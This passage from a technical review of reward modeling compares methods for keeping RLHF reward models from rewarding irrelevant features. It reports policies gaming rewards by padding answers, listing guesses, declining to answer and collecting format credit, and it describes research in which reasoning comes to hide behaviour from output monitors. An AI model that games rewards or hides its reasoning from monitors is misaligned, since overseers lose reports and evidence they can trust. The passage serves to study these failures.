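The choice of dataset may also exaggerate the effect. Across the six datasets in the paper's first version, DEPTH had its highest hallucination rate and lowest F1 on SciERC. Its hallucination rate on FOBIE was only 2.7%, so the restriction may help less there.

SciERC's labels are also uncertain. One expert annotated every abstract, and four others annotated 12% of them again. Luan and colleagues report a kappa of 67.8% for relations, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100% means perfect agreement. Noisy labels might make a reward model more likely to rely on irrelevant text in a large input, since it can memorize that text to fit labels that the sentence doesn't explain. An ablation on a more consistently labeled dataset would help show whether this matters.

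No other group appears to have published a replication. Yang and colleagues did not test how much the unrestricted reward model's scores changed when the irrelevant text was edited. The restricted model's scores would stay the same in such a test, so only the unrestricted model's result would be informative. If its scores barely changed when the rationale or worked examples were edited, spurious reward would be an unlikely cause of the extra hallucinations.

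### Separating the prompt from the response

DEPTH restricts the prompt and the response together, and Yang and colleagues never tested either restriction alone. A two-by-two experiment would train four reward models, one for each combination of the two restrictions, and then train a policy on each model's scores.

| Reward model's prompt | Full response | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | The ablated version | Untested |
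| Scored part only | Untested | DEPTH |

Suppose the experiment reproduced the published hallucination rates of 31.4% with the full prompt and full response, and 12.6% with the restricted prompt and only the label. Suppose the two untested combinations gave 28% with the full prompt and only the label, and 14% with the restricted prompt and full response. Restricting the prompt would then lower the rate by an average of 16.4 points (17.4 with full responses and 15.4 with labels only). Restricting the response would lower it by an average of 2.4 points (3.4 with the full prompt and 1.4 with the restricted prompt). The long prompt would be the main problem, and a developer could keep the rationales with little increase in hallucinations. If the two untested results were swapped, the rationales would be the main problem instead.

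Both outcomes are plausible. The worked examples in DEPTH's prompt are chosen at random, and such examples seem to contain little useful information about a new sentence. On SciERC, *GPT-RE* reports an F1 of 17.9 with randomly chosen examples and 69.0 with examples selected by a model trained on the task. Removing the random examples from the reward model's input should therefore lose little useful information.

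The rationales are harder to predict. Some rewards in relation extraction are designed to depend on the reasoning. *The Answer Lies Within*, for example, rewards a model for reasoning that contains phrases from a dictionary the model generated itself, because a reward for the answer alone gives little guidance about the reasoning. But a learned reward model could respond to many other features of a rationale.

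For a fair comparison, all four reward models should train on the same preference pairs, with a token limit high enough to fit the longest input. The policy should write a rationale with every label, so that its responses resemble those in the pairs. DEPTH's second pass could hide differences between the policies, so the experiment should leave it out. A fifth reward model could receive the restricted prompt, padded with neutral text to the length of the full prompt. If it did as badly as the model with the full prompt, the problem would be length alone.

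Each version needs several runs. On Yang and colleagues' machine, one SciERC run took 2.6 hours for the reward model and 3.1 days for PPO, so three runs of each of the four versions would take about 39 days. Full-text reward models would probably take longer. FOBIE is a practical choice for a second dataset because it would take about 21 days at the published speeds.

Researchers could learn a lot before starting PPO by reporting pairwise accuracy for each gold label and measuring how much the score gaps change when they swap the rationales or worked examples in held-out pairs.

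The size of these changes may matter more than whether the ranking flips. If the reward gap between the right and wrong labels shrinks from 1.2 to 0.1, pairwise accuracy stays the same, but the incentive to choose the right label is much weaker. *Reward Auditor* (2025) compared the change in reward models' accuracy after such edits with the win rates of policies trained on them, and found a weak correlation of −0.26 (p = 0.47). The p-value implies only about ten reward models, so a moderate correlation remains possible. A measure of risk based on the whole distribution of the reward model's confidence predicted the win rates much better.

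## Experiments with methods that read the whole text and correct for it

A template can't extract the important part of an essay or a page of advice, so a reward model for these tasks has to read the whole response. Several research groups have tried to make such models ignore irrelevant features. Most of the groups change the network or its training pairs, and one rewrites each response in neutral language before scoring it.

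### Separating the factors inside the network

The eight researchers who built DEPTH later developed CausalRM, a method that needs no template. It gives the reward model the full prompt and response and trains the network to sort their content into two parts (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*).

An ordinary reward model computes its score directly from h, the network's internal state at the last token. CausalRM first converts h into two shorter lists of numbers. The list z_c, with 128 numbers, is meant to hold whatever determines the preference, and z_n, with 512, is meant to hold everything else. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in z_c. During training, the network outputs a mean and a spread for each number and draws the value at random from the distribution they describe. When it scores responses for a policy, it uses the means instead.

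The network trains to minimize a loss with five terms:

L = L_pref + 0.001 · K_c + 0.001 · R + 0.001 · K_n − 0.05 · L_adv.

- **L_pref** is the ordinary pairwise loss, computed from z_c.
- **K_c** is the KL divergence between the distribution of z_c and a standard normal distribution. Storing information in z_c moves its values away from that distribution, so this term charges the network for everything the score can use.
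- **R** is the squared error when a linear layer reconstructs h from z_c and z_n together. It discourages the network from simply discarding information.
- **K_n** limits the information in z_n in the same way that K_c limits z_c.
- **L_adv** is the pairwise loss of a second scorer, the adversary, which tries to predict the preference from z_n alone.

Training adjusts the adversary to lower L_adv and, because of the minus sign, adjusts the rest of the network to raise it. A gradient reversal layer does both in one step by passing z_n to the adversary unchanged and multiplying the gradient by −1 on the way back. Suppose a high value in one position of z_n predicts the preferred response. The adversary learns to put more weight on that position, and the reversed gradient changes the rest of the network so that the position becomes less predictive. If z_n loses all information about preferences,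 the adversary can do no better than chance, and L_adv is 0.69.

Like the pairwise loss, the added terms treat all features that predict the preference the same way. If longer responses usually win, length helps the adversary predict the preference, so the adversarial term pushes information about length out of z_n. The reconstruction term then encourages the network to keep that information in z_c, where the score can use it, and only K_c counteracts this. The paper's proof that a model can recover the relevant factors assumes that the learned factors stay the same across environments where the irrelevant factors vary, but no term in the loss enforces this.

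The researchers tested CausalRM by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in a set of conversations. The phrase then appears only in the preferred response in 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4%. A reward model using only this phrase could lower its average loss from 0.69 to 0.37 by giving it a bonus of 2.8 points. Storing the phrase in z_c as a mean of +2 when present and −2 when absent would add only about 0.004 to the loss, so K_c seems far too weak to keep it out.

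The cue nevertheless had little effect on CausalRM. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random in 30% of responses, its accuracy was 70.6%, only 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data. A standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%. The distribution-matching penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which requires the cue to be specified in advance, reached 67.1%.

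Each ablation removes one part of the loss. The first two columns give pairwise accuracy on mathematics, for the two benchmarks behind the training data and for five others. The last column gives the results of the planted-phrase test.

| Version | Mathematics, same benchmarks | Mathematics, other benchmarks | Planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% |
| No reconstruction | 68.5% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
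| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% |
| No K_c | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% |
| No K_n | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| Neither K_c nor K_n | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% |
| One list instead of two | 66.1% | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Standard reward model | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% |

These results don't fit the intended explanation well. Removing K_c, the only term that limits what the score can use, lowered performance on the planted-phrase test by just 0.5 points. Removing K_n lowered it by 6.7 points, although the score never uses z_n. Without either term, CausalRM did worse than both guessing and a standard reward model with no correction. The full combination works, but the reason is unclear, which makes it hard to predict when it will fail.

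The row for one list instead of two doesn't isolate the effect of the split. Its figures are identical to those of InfoRM, an earlier method that the researchers used as a baseline, and they ran InfoRM with a weight of 0.1 on its KL term, 100 times CausalRM's weight. They report that in their sensitivity tests a weight of 0.01 already lowers CausalRM's accuracy, so the stronger penalty may account for part of the gap.

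CausalRM also improved the policies trained on its scores. On the two mathematics benchmarks that the training data came from, the policy's final answers were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% after training with a standard reward model. On the other five benchmarks, the figures were 89.6% and 83.1%. The policy trained with InfoRM reached only 48.0% on the first two, because it often stopped without giving an answer in the required box. A program that extracts the answer would have detected this failure.

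On conversational tasks, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy's responses in 54.8% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 12.1%, with ties in the rest. Two other AI judges gave similar results.

In the most useful experiment for judging templates, the researchers replaced the boxed answer in 700 correct solutions with a wrong one and left the reasoning unchanged. The standard reward model lowered its score in only 65.0% of cases, compared with 86.1% for CausalRM. In the reverse test, CausalRM raised its score for 86.6% of wrong solutions that were given a correct answer. CausalRM still failed to penalize about one in seven of the new wrong answers, whereas a program that compares the extracted answer with the right one would catch nearly all of them.

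The evidence on length is weaker. The researchers grouped preferred solutions by length and compared the average reward of each group. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the distribution-matching penalty, and 0.12 for ODIN, which learns separate rewards for length and quality. But each group contains different solutions, so even equal averages wouldn't guarantee that the reward is independent of length.

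### Predicting the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good response should reveal what the user asked. They train a linear decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from features of the response. Each of their 20,000 prompts has four responses from different sources. The responses differ in length and tone but share an intent, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they share.

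The squared prediction error, s, measures how poorly a response matches its prompt. Lu and colleagues add the difference in errors to the pairwise loss:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ + k · (s⁺ − s⁻)).

If the preferred response matches the prompt better, s⁺ − s⁻ is negative and the reward model has to widen its score gap to compensate. With perfect training, the model learns the usual reward minus k · s.

Lu and colleagues set k to 64,000 for their larger model, which makes the extra term act more like a switch than a gentle correction. Suppose the reward gap is 1.2. In ordinary training, the pair's update weight would be 1 − σ(1.2), or 0.23. If the preferred response's error is 0.003 lower than the rejected one's, the extra term is −192 and the weight rises to almost 1. If its error is 0.003 higher, the weight falls to almost 0 and the pair has almost no effect. Differences of this size seem to be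 common, since the preferred response's error is more than 0.005 higher in about 7% of the training pairs. Lu and colleagues turn the term off for those pairs, because the preferred response may rightly refuse the user's request.

The first test of the decoder used 300 responses that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer or more flattering. The decoder gave the original response a lower error 87.7% of the time. Training it on one response for each of 80,000 prompts gave 83.3%, so having several responses per prompt helped more than having more prompts. The decoder picked the preferred response over the rejected one only 48.7% of the time. Its error is therefore a poor indicator of which response people prefer, and it does not indicate whether a response is true. In one example, the original wrongly claims that people in some places call tacos burritos, and the rewrite repeats the mistake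 more enthusiastically. The decoder gives the original a lower error (0.7713 versus 0.7767) only because of its style.

They then ran two tests on the finished reward models. For each preferred response, GPT-4o-mini wrote a longer version, a shortened version of the longer one, and another long version that drifted slightly off topic. The topic test compared the two long versions. A standard reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, favored the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the corrected model. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the rate rose from 39.8% to 56.4%.

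In the length test, the standard 9B model scored 24.6% and the corrected one 48.0%. Lu and colleagues don't state whether the longer or the shorter version counts as correct, so the direction of the original bias is uncertain. Either way, a score near 50% is desirable because the two versions should contain the same information, but it doesn't prove that length has no effect on the model's scores.

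The correction only slightly improved the reward models' choices. When the models picked the best of eight responses to each prompt, the corrected model's picks won 49.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 after adjusting for length, and the standard model's won 48.3%. Without the adjustment, both won 41.0%.

### Changing the training pairs

Other methods leave the network unchanged and add training pairs in which an irrelevant feature no longer predicts the preference. Liu and colleagues introduced RRM, the forerunner of these methods, in 2024. They shuffle the dataset twice, which gives each prompt four responses from two other prompts. Together with the prompt's own two responses, these allow eight new comparisons with a winner and six ties.

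These additions greatly weaken a cue such as length. Suppose the preferred response is longer in 80% of the original pairs, and lengths don't depend on the prompt. In the eight new comparisons with a winner, the winner is longer half the time on average, because the original preferred and rejected responses win equally often. If training used all eight along with the original comparison, the longer response would win in (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 53%, of them. Training on the ties also penalizes any remaining bonus for length.

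RRM raised a Gemma 2 9B reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Liu and colleagues also used the two reward models to label data for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, the policy trained with RRM's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the policy trained with the original reward model's labels.

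*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds training pairs that teach the reward model which qualities should matter. A language model lists the qualities a good answer needs, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. If the rewrite makes an answer less accurate, the original is labeled as the better answer in the new pair.

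Their method, Crome, also creates "irrelevant query neutrals" by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. Suppose an accurate, detailed answer about vaccines beats a vague one. If both appear under a question about repairing a bicycle, neither helps, so the detailed one should no longer earn a bonus for its length or confident tone. Nobody has to name these features in advance. For a score gap Δ, the loss on a tie is

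−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This equals 0.69 when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. (The formula printed in the paper has a sign error that would reward large gaps.) Crome trains only on new pairs that a standard reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

Srivastava and colleagues compared irrelevant queries with two ways of producing ties by rewriting answers. One paraphrases an answer, and the other rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content but keeps its original style. Every version with ties beat a version without them. Irrelevant queries did best on RewardBench, and the content-matching rewrites did best on reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrasing and added irrelevant text. The researchers warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's content, which makes the tie label wrong. Attaching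 an irrelevant query avoids this because the answers stay the same.

Three papers report RewardBench results for RRM with Gemma 2 9B, which gives some idea of how reliable its improvement is. The table shows the average over the benchmark's four categories. "Pairwise" models take both responses at once, and "separate" models score each response on its own, as DEPTH's model does.

| Study and reward model type | Standard | RRM | Study's own newer method |
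|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pairwise | 80.6% | 84.2% | None |
| Srivastava and colleagues, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, separate | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, separate | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

RRM helped every time, but the gain varied from 1.3 to 4.3 points. Each newer method beat RRM in tests run by the newer method's inventors, who also had to reproduce RRM. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM because their reward model had no built-in way to handle ties.

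Averages also hide lower accuracy on safety questions. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the standard model's safety accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 88.2% for their own method and 81.0% for RRM. They explain that a refusal can look off topic compared with a harmful but direct answer. This may also explain RRM's lower accuracy, since RRM rewards responses for fitting their prompts. Crome, by contrast, raised safety accuracy from 77.5% to 87.1% in its pairwise form, perhaps because some of its rewritten pairs show directly what makes an answer unsafe.

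Relation extraction would need different ties. If USED-FOR and NO-RELATION are both paired with an unrelated sentence, NO-RELATION is probably correct, so the two answers aren't equally good. Labeling them a tie would teach the reward model to ignore a distinction the task depends on.

DEPTH's pairs could instead vary the label and the rationale separately. Some pairs would have the same rationale but different labels, and the response with the correct label would be preferred. Others would have the same label but different rationales, and neither response would be preferred. The shared rationales would have to support the wrong label as often as the right one, or the reward model could just check whether the label matches the rationale. This design would discourage rewards for persuasive writing while leaving the rationale in the input. Unlike a template, it would cover only the kinds of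 rationale in the training data, and a policy might find other kinds that raise its reward.

### Rewriting before scoring

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed fields with the removal of style. It trains a small language model to propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. For each of five researchers (two PhD researchers and three language models), it trains a reward model on that researcher's ratings of 2,000 ideas. Research ideas have no correct answer to extract, and an idea described as "revolutionary" might score higher without being any better.

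The policy writes each idea in JSON with a title, a description and a short summary. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then rewrites all three fields in plain language. Its instructions are to remove promotional words such as "paradigm-shifting" and any certainty that the text doesn't support, without changing the scientific content. The reward models receive the research request and the rewritten fields. Those trained on ratings from language models also receive a literature review.

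The fields determine which text counts toward the score, and the rewriter controls its wording, which a template alone can't do. If two versions of an idea differ only in hype and the rewriter turns them into the same text, they get the same score for taste. Reinforcement learning still adjusts the probabilities of the policy's original words.

Other parts of the reward use the original text. A separate judge deducts up to one point each for problems with faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, so an idea that presents hoped-for results as findings can lose points even if the rewriter tones the claim down. Ideas longer than 2,000 characters also lose up to two points, so padding can lower the reward even if the rewriter removes it.

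The rewriter can still change the content. If the policy describes an experiment vaguely, the rewriter may describe it more clearly, and the policy then gets credit for a decision it never made. The rewriter also has to handle words like "first", which may be hype or the actual contribution. Its instructions allow it to keep such words when they are "necessary factual content", but to apply that rule it must judge whether the claim is true. Reward models trained on human ratings accept at most 2,304 tokens, so when space is short the rewriter has to use fewer words and could remove a detail that the researcher cares about. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well rewriting preserves content.

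The training data may also differ from the text the reward model later scores. The researchers rated the ideas as originally written, and the rewriter seems to run only during reinforcement learning. DEPTH avoids this mismatch by applying its template to both the training data and the scored text.

The direct evidence for rewriting is weak. Gu and colleagues trained one policy with the rewriter and one without it, then had GPT-5.6 Terra, the model whose preferences both were trained to match, compare their ideas. Terra preferred the idea from the policy trained with rewriting in 45 of 76 pairs. If Terra were equally likely to prefer either policy's idea, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. Removing the quality judge had a much larger effect, with the full system winning 69 of 76 comparisons against the version without it. The paper's evaluation template also gives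 Terra neutral rewrites of the ideas, so the comparison may miss the promotional language that the rewriter is supposed to discourage.

A better test would use plain and promotional versions of ideas with known content and measure whether each pair's scores become closer after rewriting. It should also include pairs that differ in substance, such as when one version lacks a control group, to check that the rewriter doesn't hide the flaw by fixing it.

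### Compared with a fixed template

None of these papers tests its method against a fixed template. RRM and Crome came out before DEPTH. The CausalRM paper cites DEPTH and describes its template as tailored to relation extraction, but its experiments cover only mathematics and dialogue. The same team built CausalRM and DEPTH with the same version of OpenRLHF on the same type of machine, so a comparison would have been convenient. Without one, the methods can be compared only by design and results on different tasks.

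| Method | Guarantee | Extra cost | Suitable tasks | If the division is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Changes to unscored fields never affect the score | Almost none, and the input is shorter | Tasks with an answer that a program can extract | The reward model never receives something it needs |
| CausalRM | None for a particular response | About 5% more reward model training time | Any task with preference pairs | A cue stays in the score, or a real quality drops out |
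| RRM and Crome | None outside the training data | Many more pairs, which a language model must write for Crome | Tasks where an answer to one prompt is useless for another | False ties teach the model to ignore real differences |
| Neutral rewriting | Only as good as the rewriter | One extra generated text per response | Prose whose content matters more than its style | The reward model scores content that the policy didn't write |

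The methods differ most in how much computation they need during reinforcement learning. CausalRM took 6.5 hours to train for mathematics, compared with 6.2 for a standard reward model, and it adds almost no computation to scoring. RRM and Crome leave scoring unchanged. TIGER samples 384 ideas for each policy update, and a 27-billion-parameter model must rewrite each one.

Errors are also easier to find in a template. A developer could read DEPTH's template and see if it left out a necessary field. CausalRM's z_c is a list of 128 numbers, so to find out whether it stored a particular cue, the developer would have to think of that cue and test for it. The planted-phrase experiments are encouraging, but the researchers chose the phrase and knew what to look for.

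For relation extraction, a template is a better choice than the other methods unless the rationale is part of the intended output. The method of Lu and colleagues has little information to use there, since a label such as USED-FOR reveals almost nothing about the sentence it describes. For essays and advice, the other methods are better than a template. Where a task has both an extractable answer and prose that matters to the user, a developer could apply one of the other methods to the separate score for the prose, because a template doesn't prevent length and tone from affecting that score.

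## Training runs that reward only the answer

A restricted reward model does not score the rationale, but the policy may still write one, and training can still change it. DEPTH's responses probably contained little besides the label, so the evidence on such changes comes mainly from other reinforcement learning runs. In nearly all of them, a program or a language model compares an extracted answer with a reference answer. These runs are only analogous to DEPTH. They show what happens to unscored text and how policies exploit a scored field, but not whether hiding text from a learned reward model improves its scores.

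### How a reward for one field reaches every token

PPO assigns credit by comparing the final reward, R, with the critic's predictions. Let Vₜ be the reward the critic predicts just before token t. Apart from the drift penalty, only the last token receives a reward, so each earlier token contributes only the change in the prediction, Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ. The last token, T, contributes R − V_T.

PPO's usual estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds up these contributions from token t onward. Two settings, the discount and λ, can make later contributions count for less, but DEPTH sets both to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel:

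Aₜ = (Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ) + (Vₜ₊₂ − Vₜ₊₁) + … + (R − V_T) = R − Vₜ.

This formula doesn't depend on which field a token belongs to, so words in the rationale get credit the same way the label does.

In the earlier example, USED-FOR scores 1.5, NO-RELATION scores 0.3 and the critic predicts 0.9 at the start. Suppose the policy first writes a sentence pointing out the verb "improve", and then chooses USED-FOR 80% of the time instead of 50%. The prediction rises to 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.26. Counted as a single step, the sentence has an advantage of +0.6 if the policy goes on to write USED-FOR and −0.6 if it writes NO-RELATION. The average advantage is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.36, which equals the rise in expected reward from 0.9 to 1.26.

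Reinforcement learning therefore strengthens text before the answer to the extent that it leads to better-scoring answers, whether or not the text is true or readable. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) uses the term "thought state" for tokens that don't affect how a response is evaluated, and predicts that reinforcement learning will lead language models to think before answering.

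PPO's critic keeps the advantage of text after the answer close to zero, but most of the runs below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A rationale written after a correct label therefore gets as much credit as the label. This credit cancels out across many samples, because every possible continuation gets the same amount, but it adds noise.

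Length can turn that noise into a bias. If training averages over the tokens in each response, each token in a correct 50-token response has five times the weight of a token in a correct 250-token response. The policy then learns to stop sooner when it is right, while extra tokens in a wrong response reduce the penalty on each token.

The drift penalty is the only part of DEPTH's objective that applies directly to unscored text, and it is weak. Suppose the starting model had a 1% chance of stopping right after the label, and the trained policy has a 99% chance. Stopping there reduces the reward by 0.01 × log 99, or about 0.05. Several of the runs below have no drift penalty.

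### Explanations that shrink

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models at Meta that read a post and a policy, reason step by step, and then output true or false in JSON. When the researchers rewarded only the final label, the models' explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and many had almost no content. Performance also soon stopped improving.

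The researchers call the shortened explanations reward hacking, but the reward did not score explanations, and the policy may have dropped text that wasn't improving its labels. They used GRPO without a drift penalty, which could have kept the explanations closer to their original length.

The explanations also looked more accurate as they got shorter. An AI judge found fewer errors because there were fewer factual statements to check, but the researchers concluded that the reasoning was no better grounded in the content. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand kept the explanations well structured, but the model then wrote more explanations that supported the correct label while misstating the moderation policy. Counting errors per statement would help separate accuracy from brevity.

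This would hardly matter for DEPTH, but it would for a moderator who has to tell a user why a post came down.

At Meta, the explanation came before the label and often stated the conclusion, which pushed the label's probability close to 0 or 1. In those cases, the scored label mostly repeated a decision already made in the unscored explanation.

### Reasoning that grows

Answer-only rewards can also make unscored text longer. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with a reward that depended only on the final answer. These models can answer with or without a long block of reasoning first, and the researchers trained them only in the no-thinking mode.

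| Model | Average response length, in tokens | Reflection words per response | Responses rated closer to thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% |

Reflection words are expressions such as "wait" and "let me check". For the last column, the researchers used the original model's token probabilities to measure how typical a response was of that model's thinking mode. They compared responses produced after training with the original model's no-thinking responses, so the figure before training would be 50%.

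The longer text was useful, as the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues argue that much of the gain came from the model reusing its thinking-mode reasoning, which they call thinking leakage.

To test this, they identified eight directions in the original model's activations at each layer that distinguish the two modes. As the trained model generated each response, they replaced its activations along these directions with the original model's. Out of 180 attempts, the original model solved 34 problems and the trained model 74. With the replacement, the trained model solved 44, losing 30 of its 40 extra solutions. Replacing activations along eight random directions removed none of them.

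In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues tripled the weight changes from training with an answer reward. The marker that closes a block of reasoning then appeared in 51% of responses, although no block was open. The original model never wrote this marker in 1,260 no-thinking responses. The reward didn't depend on the marker, so training had apparently strengthened a whole pattern of behavior, including parts that weren't rewarded.

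This seems to have begun with the GRPO advantages. Correct responses were slightly more typical of thinking mode than wrong responses to the same question. A single training step based on these advantages moved the model's activations toward that mode. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, the activations moved slightly the other way.

The different outcomes in moderation and mathematics fit the credit formula. Long reasoning makes the answer to a competition problem more likely to be right, while moderation explanations may have had little effect on the label. The studies also differ in their models, data and drift penalties, so the comparison is only suggestive.

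Behavior that the reward doesn't score can also become more frequent without improving results. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. One version earned reward only for word overlap between its answer and the reference. It made more and more redundant searches without becoming more accurate, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Extra searches occasionally helped and rarely hurt, so the reward did little to discourage them.

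### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to be understandable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that the reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then give a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was noticeably more legible, but the models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

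Unscored reasoning can also become misleading by making the model look safer. OpenAI researchers had recommended training only against monitors that read a model's output, hoping that its reasoning would remain an accurate record. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) tested this approach by penalizing undesirable behavior only in outputs, and the reasoning still came to obscure that behavior.

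The paper identifies two causes. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking outputs may also start writing harmless-looking reasoning. Second, harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely, so reinforcement learning strengthens it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also warns that shared weights can put pressure on reasoning that isn't used to compute the reward.

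*Output Supervision* proposes a fix for each cause. One generates the reasoning and the output with separate models. The other applies the output penalty only to the output tokens, so that the penalty doesn't reinforce harmless-looking reasoning. Together, the fixes improved the tradeoff between task performance and readable evidence of bad behavior.

In relation extraction, a developer could likewise apply the label's reward only to the label tokens. This would protect the rationale from some of the pressure that reward creates, but the policy would no longer learn which reasoning leads to correct labels. Separate models would keep both kinds of learning but would require running two networks.

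### Gaming the scored field

Restricting the reward to an answer field doesn't help if the policy can put anything in that field. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained models to search for missing facts and fill in blanks in a text. They first based the answer reward on recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the policy's answer. The policy learned to add a lot of irrelevant text, since extra words could raise the score but never lower it.

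They then subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8. This reduced the padding, but the policy began listing possible answers instead. The formula shows why. If the reference is two words long, an answer can have 16 words before it loses anything, which is enough for eight two-word guesses. A 32-word answer loses only 0.2.

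A third reward worked much better. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger language model, compared each answer with the reference and returned 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues also used this model as the judge in the evaluation, where the resulting policy scored 34.7 points higher than the recall policy and 19.5 points higher than the one with the length penalty. Using the same judge for training and evaluation favors this policy, so a different judge might find a smaller gap.

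An answer can also fail by being too short. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five methods for reducing false statements. In one, FAITH, the reward accepts an answer if the reference contains it, so a single correct word is enough. The policy's biographies averaged 0.6 checkable claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. Supervised training on short answers also pushed the policy toward brevity, so the reward wasn't the only cause. The recall reward instead encourages padding, because it checks that the answer contains the reference.

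Another of the five methods, FactGRPO, rewards responses mainly according to

S / (1 + T),

where T is the number of claims in a response and S is the number that evidence supports. A biography with eight supported claims out of 12 scores 8/13, or 0.62. Adding six true claims about something else raises this to 14/19, or 0.74. The reward includes a term for relevance, but it has little influence.

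Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies that FactGRPO's policy wrote, which they describe as reward hacking. However, the rates for methods that wrote long biographies ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO's was at the bottom, and its policy made slightly fewer claims than the untrained model. The formula rewards irrelevant claims, but there is little sign that training added them. Amatya and colleagues used a smaller training budget than the original work, so with a longer run the policy might have exploited this weakness more.

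A policy can also avoid the task by giving a response that the reward accepts as valid. KnowRL, a third method, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the policy has probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average. This is more than declining earns only when p is above two-thirds, so this part of the reward favors declining on difficult questions. In the reproduction, every run that used the published learning rate or skipped the initial supervised stage ended up refusing to answer.

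Most of these exploits would fail in relation extraction, where the answer must exactly match one label, so padding or listing several guesses earns no credit. The closest parallel to declining to answer is answering NO-RELATION when unsure.

With a learned reward model, the program should also compare the answer field with the list of labels before passing it on. If the template passed the whole field to DEPTH's reward model unchecked, a policy could write "USED-FOR or PART-OF" or a sentence of argument in it, and the score would be as unpredictable as for an empty field. Verma's answer extractor for mathematics is similarly strict and returns nothing unless the response contains exactly one boxed answer.

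### Making format a condition

Verma argues that a policy will collect a separate reward for format without solving the task, because formatting is easier than answering correctly. The format score can rise to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. He proposes multiplying the format and accuracy scores instead of adding them, so that a response earns a reward only if both its answer and its format are correct.

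Keeping the format reward small doesn't solve the problem under GRPO. Suppose formatting is worth 0.1 and correctness 0.9, and the policy writes five responses with wrong answers, one of them well formatted. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the formatted response an advantage of +1.79. A single correct response among four wrong ones would get the same advantage if all five had the same format. The small weight has no effect in this group because the division cancels it. If the format and correctness rewards are multiplied instead of added, all five responses get zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

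The main drawback of a gate is that the policy can't learn the format from the gated reward if its answers are almost never right. Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning first, so that the policy already follows the format and gets some answers right when reinforcement learning begins.

The book's most detailed results come from applying the same idea to the search agent. Verma first added rewards for supporting an answer with the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for malformed, repeated or excessive searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the agent behaved like a good researcher and its training reward rose to 0.50, but the average share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

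The revised reward was

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · b,

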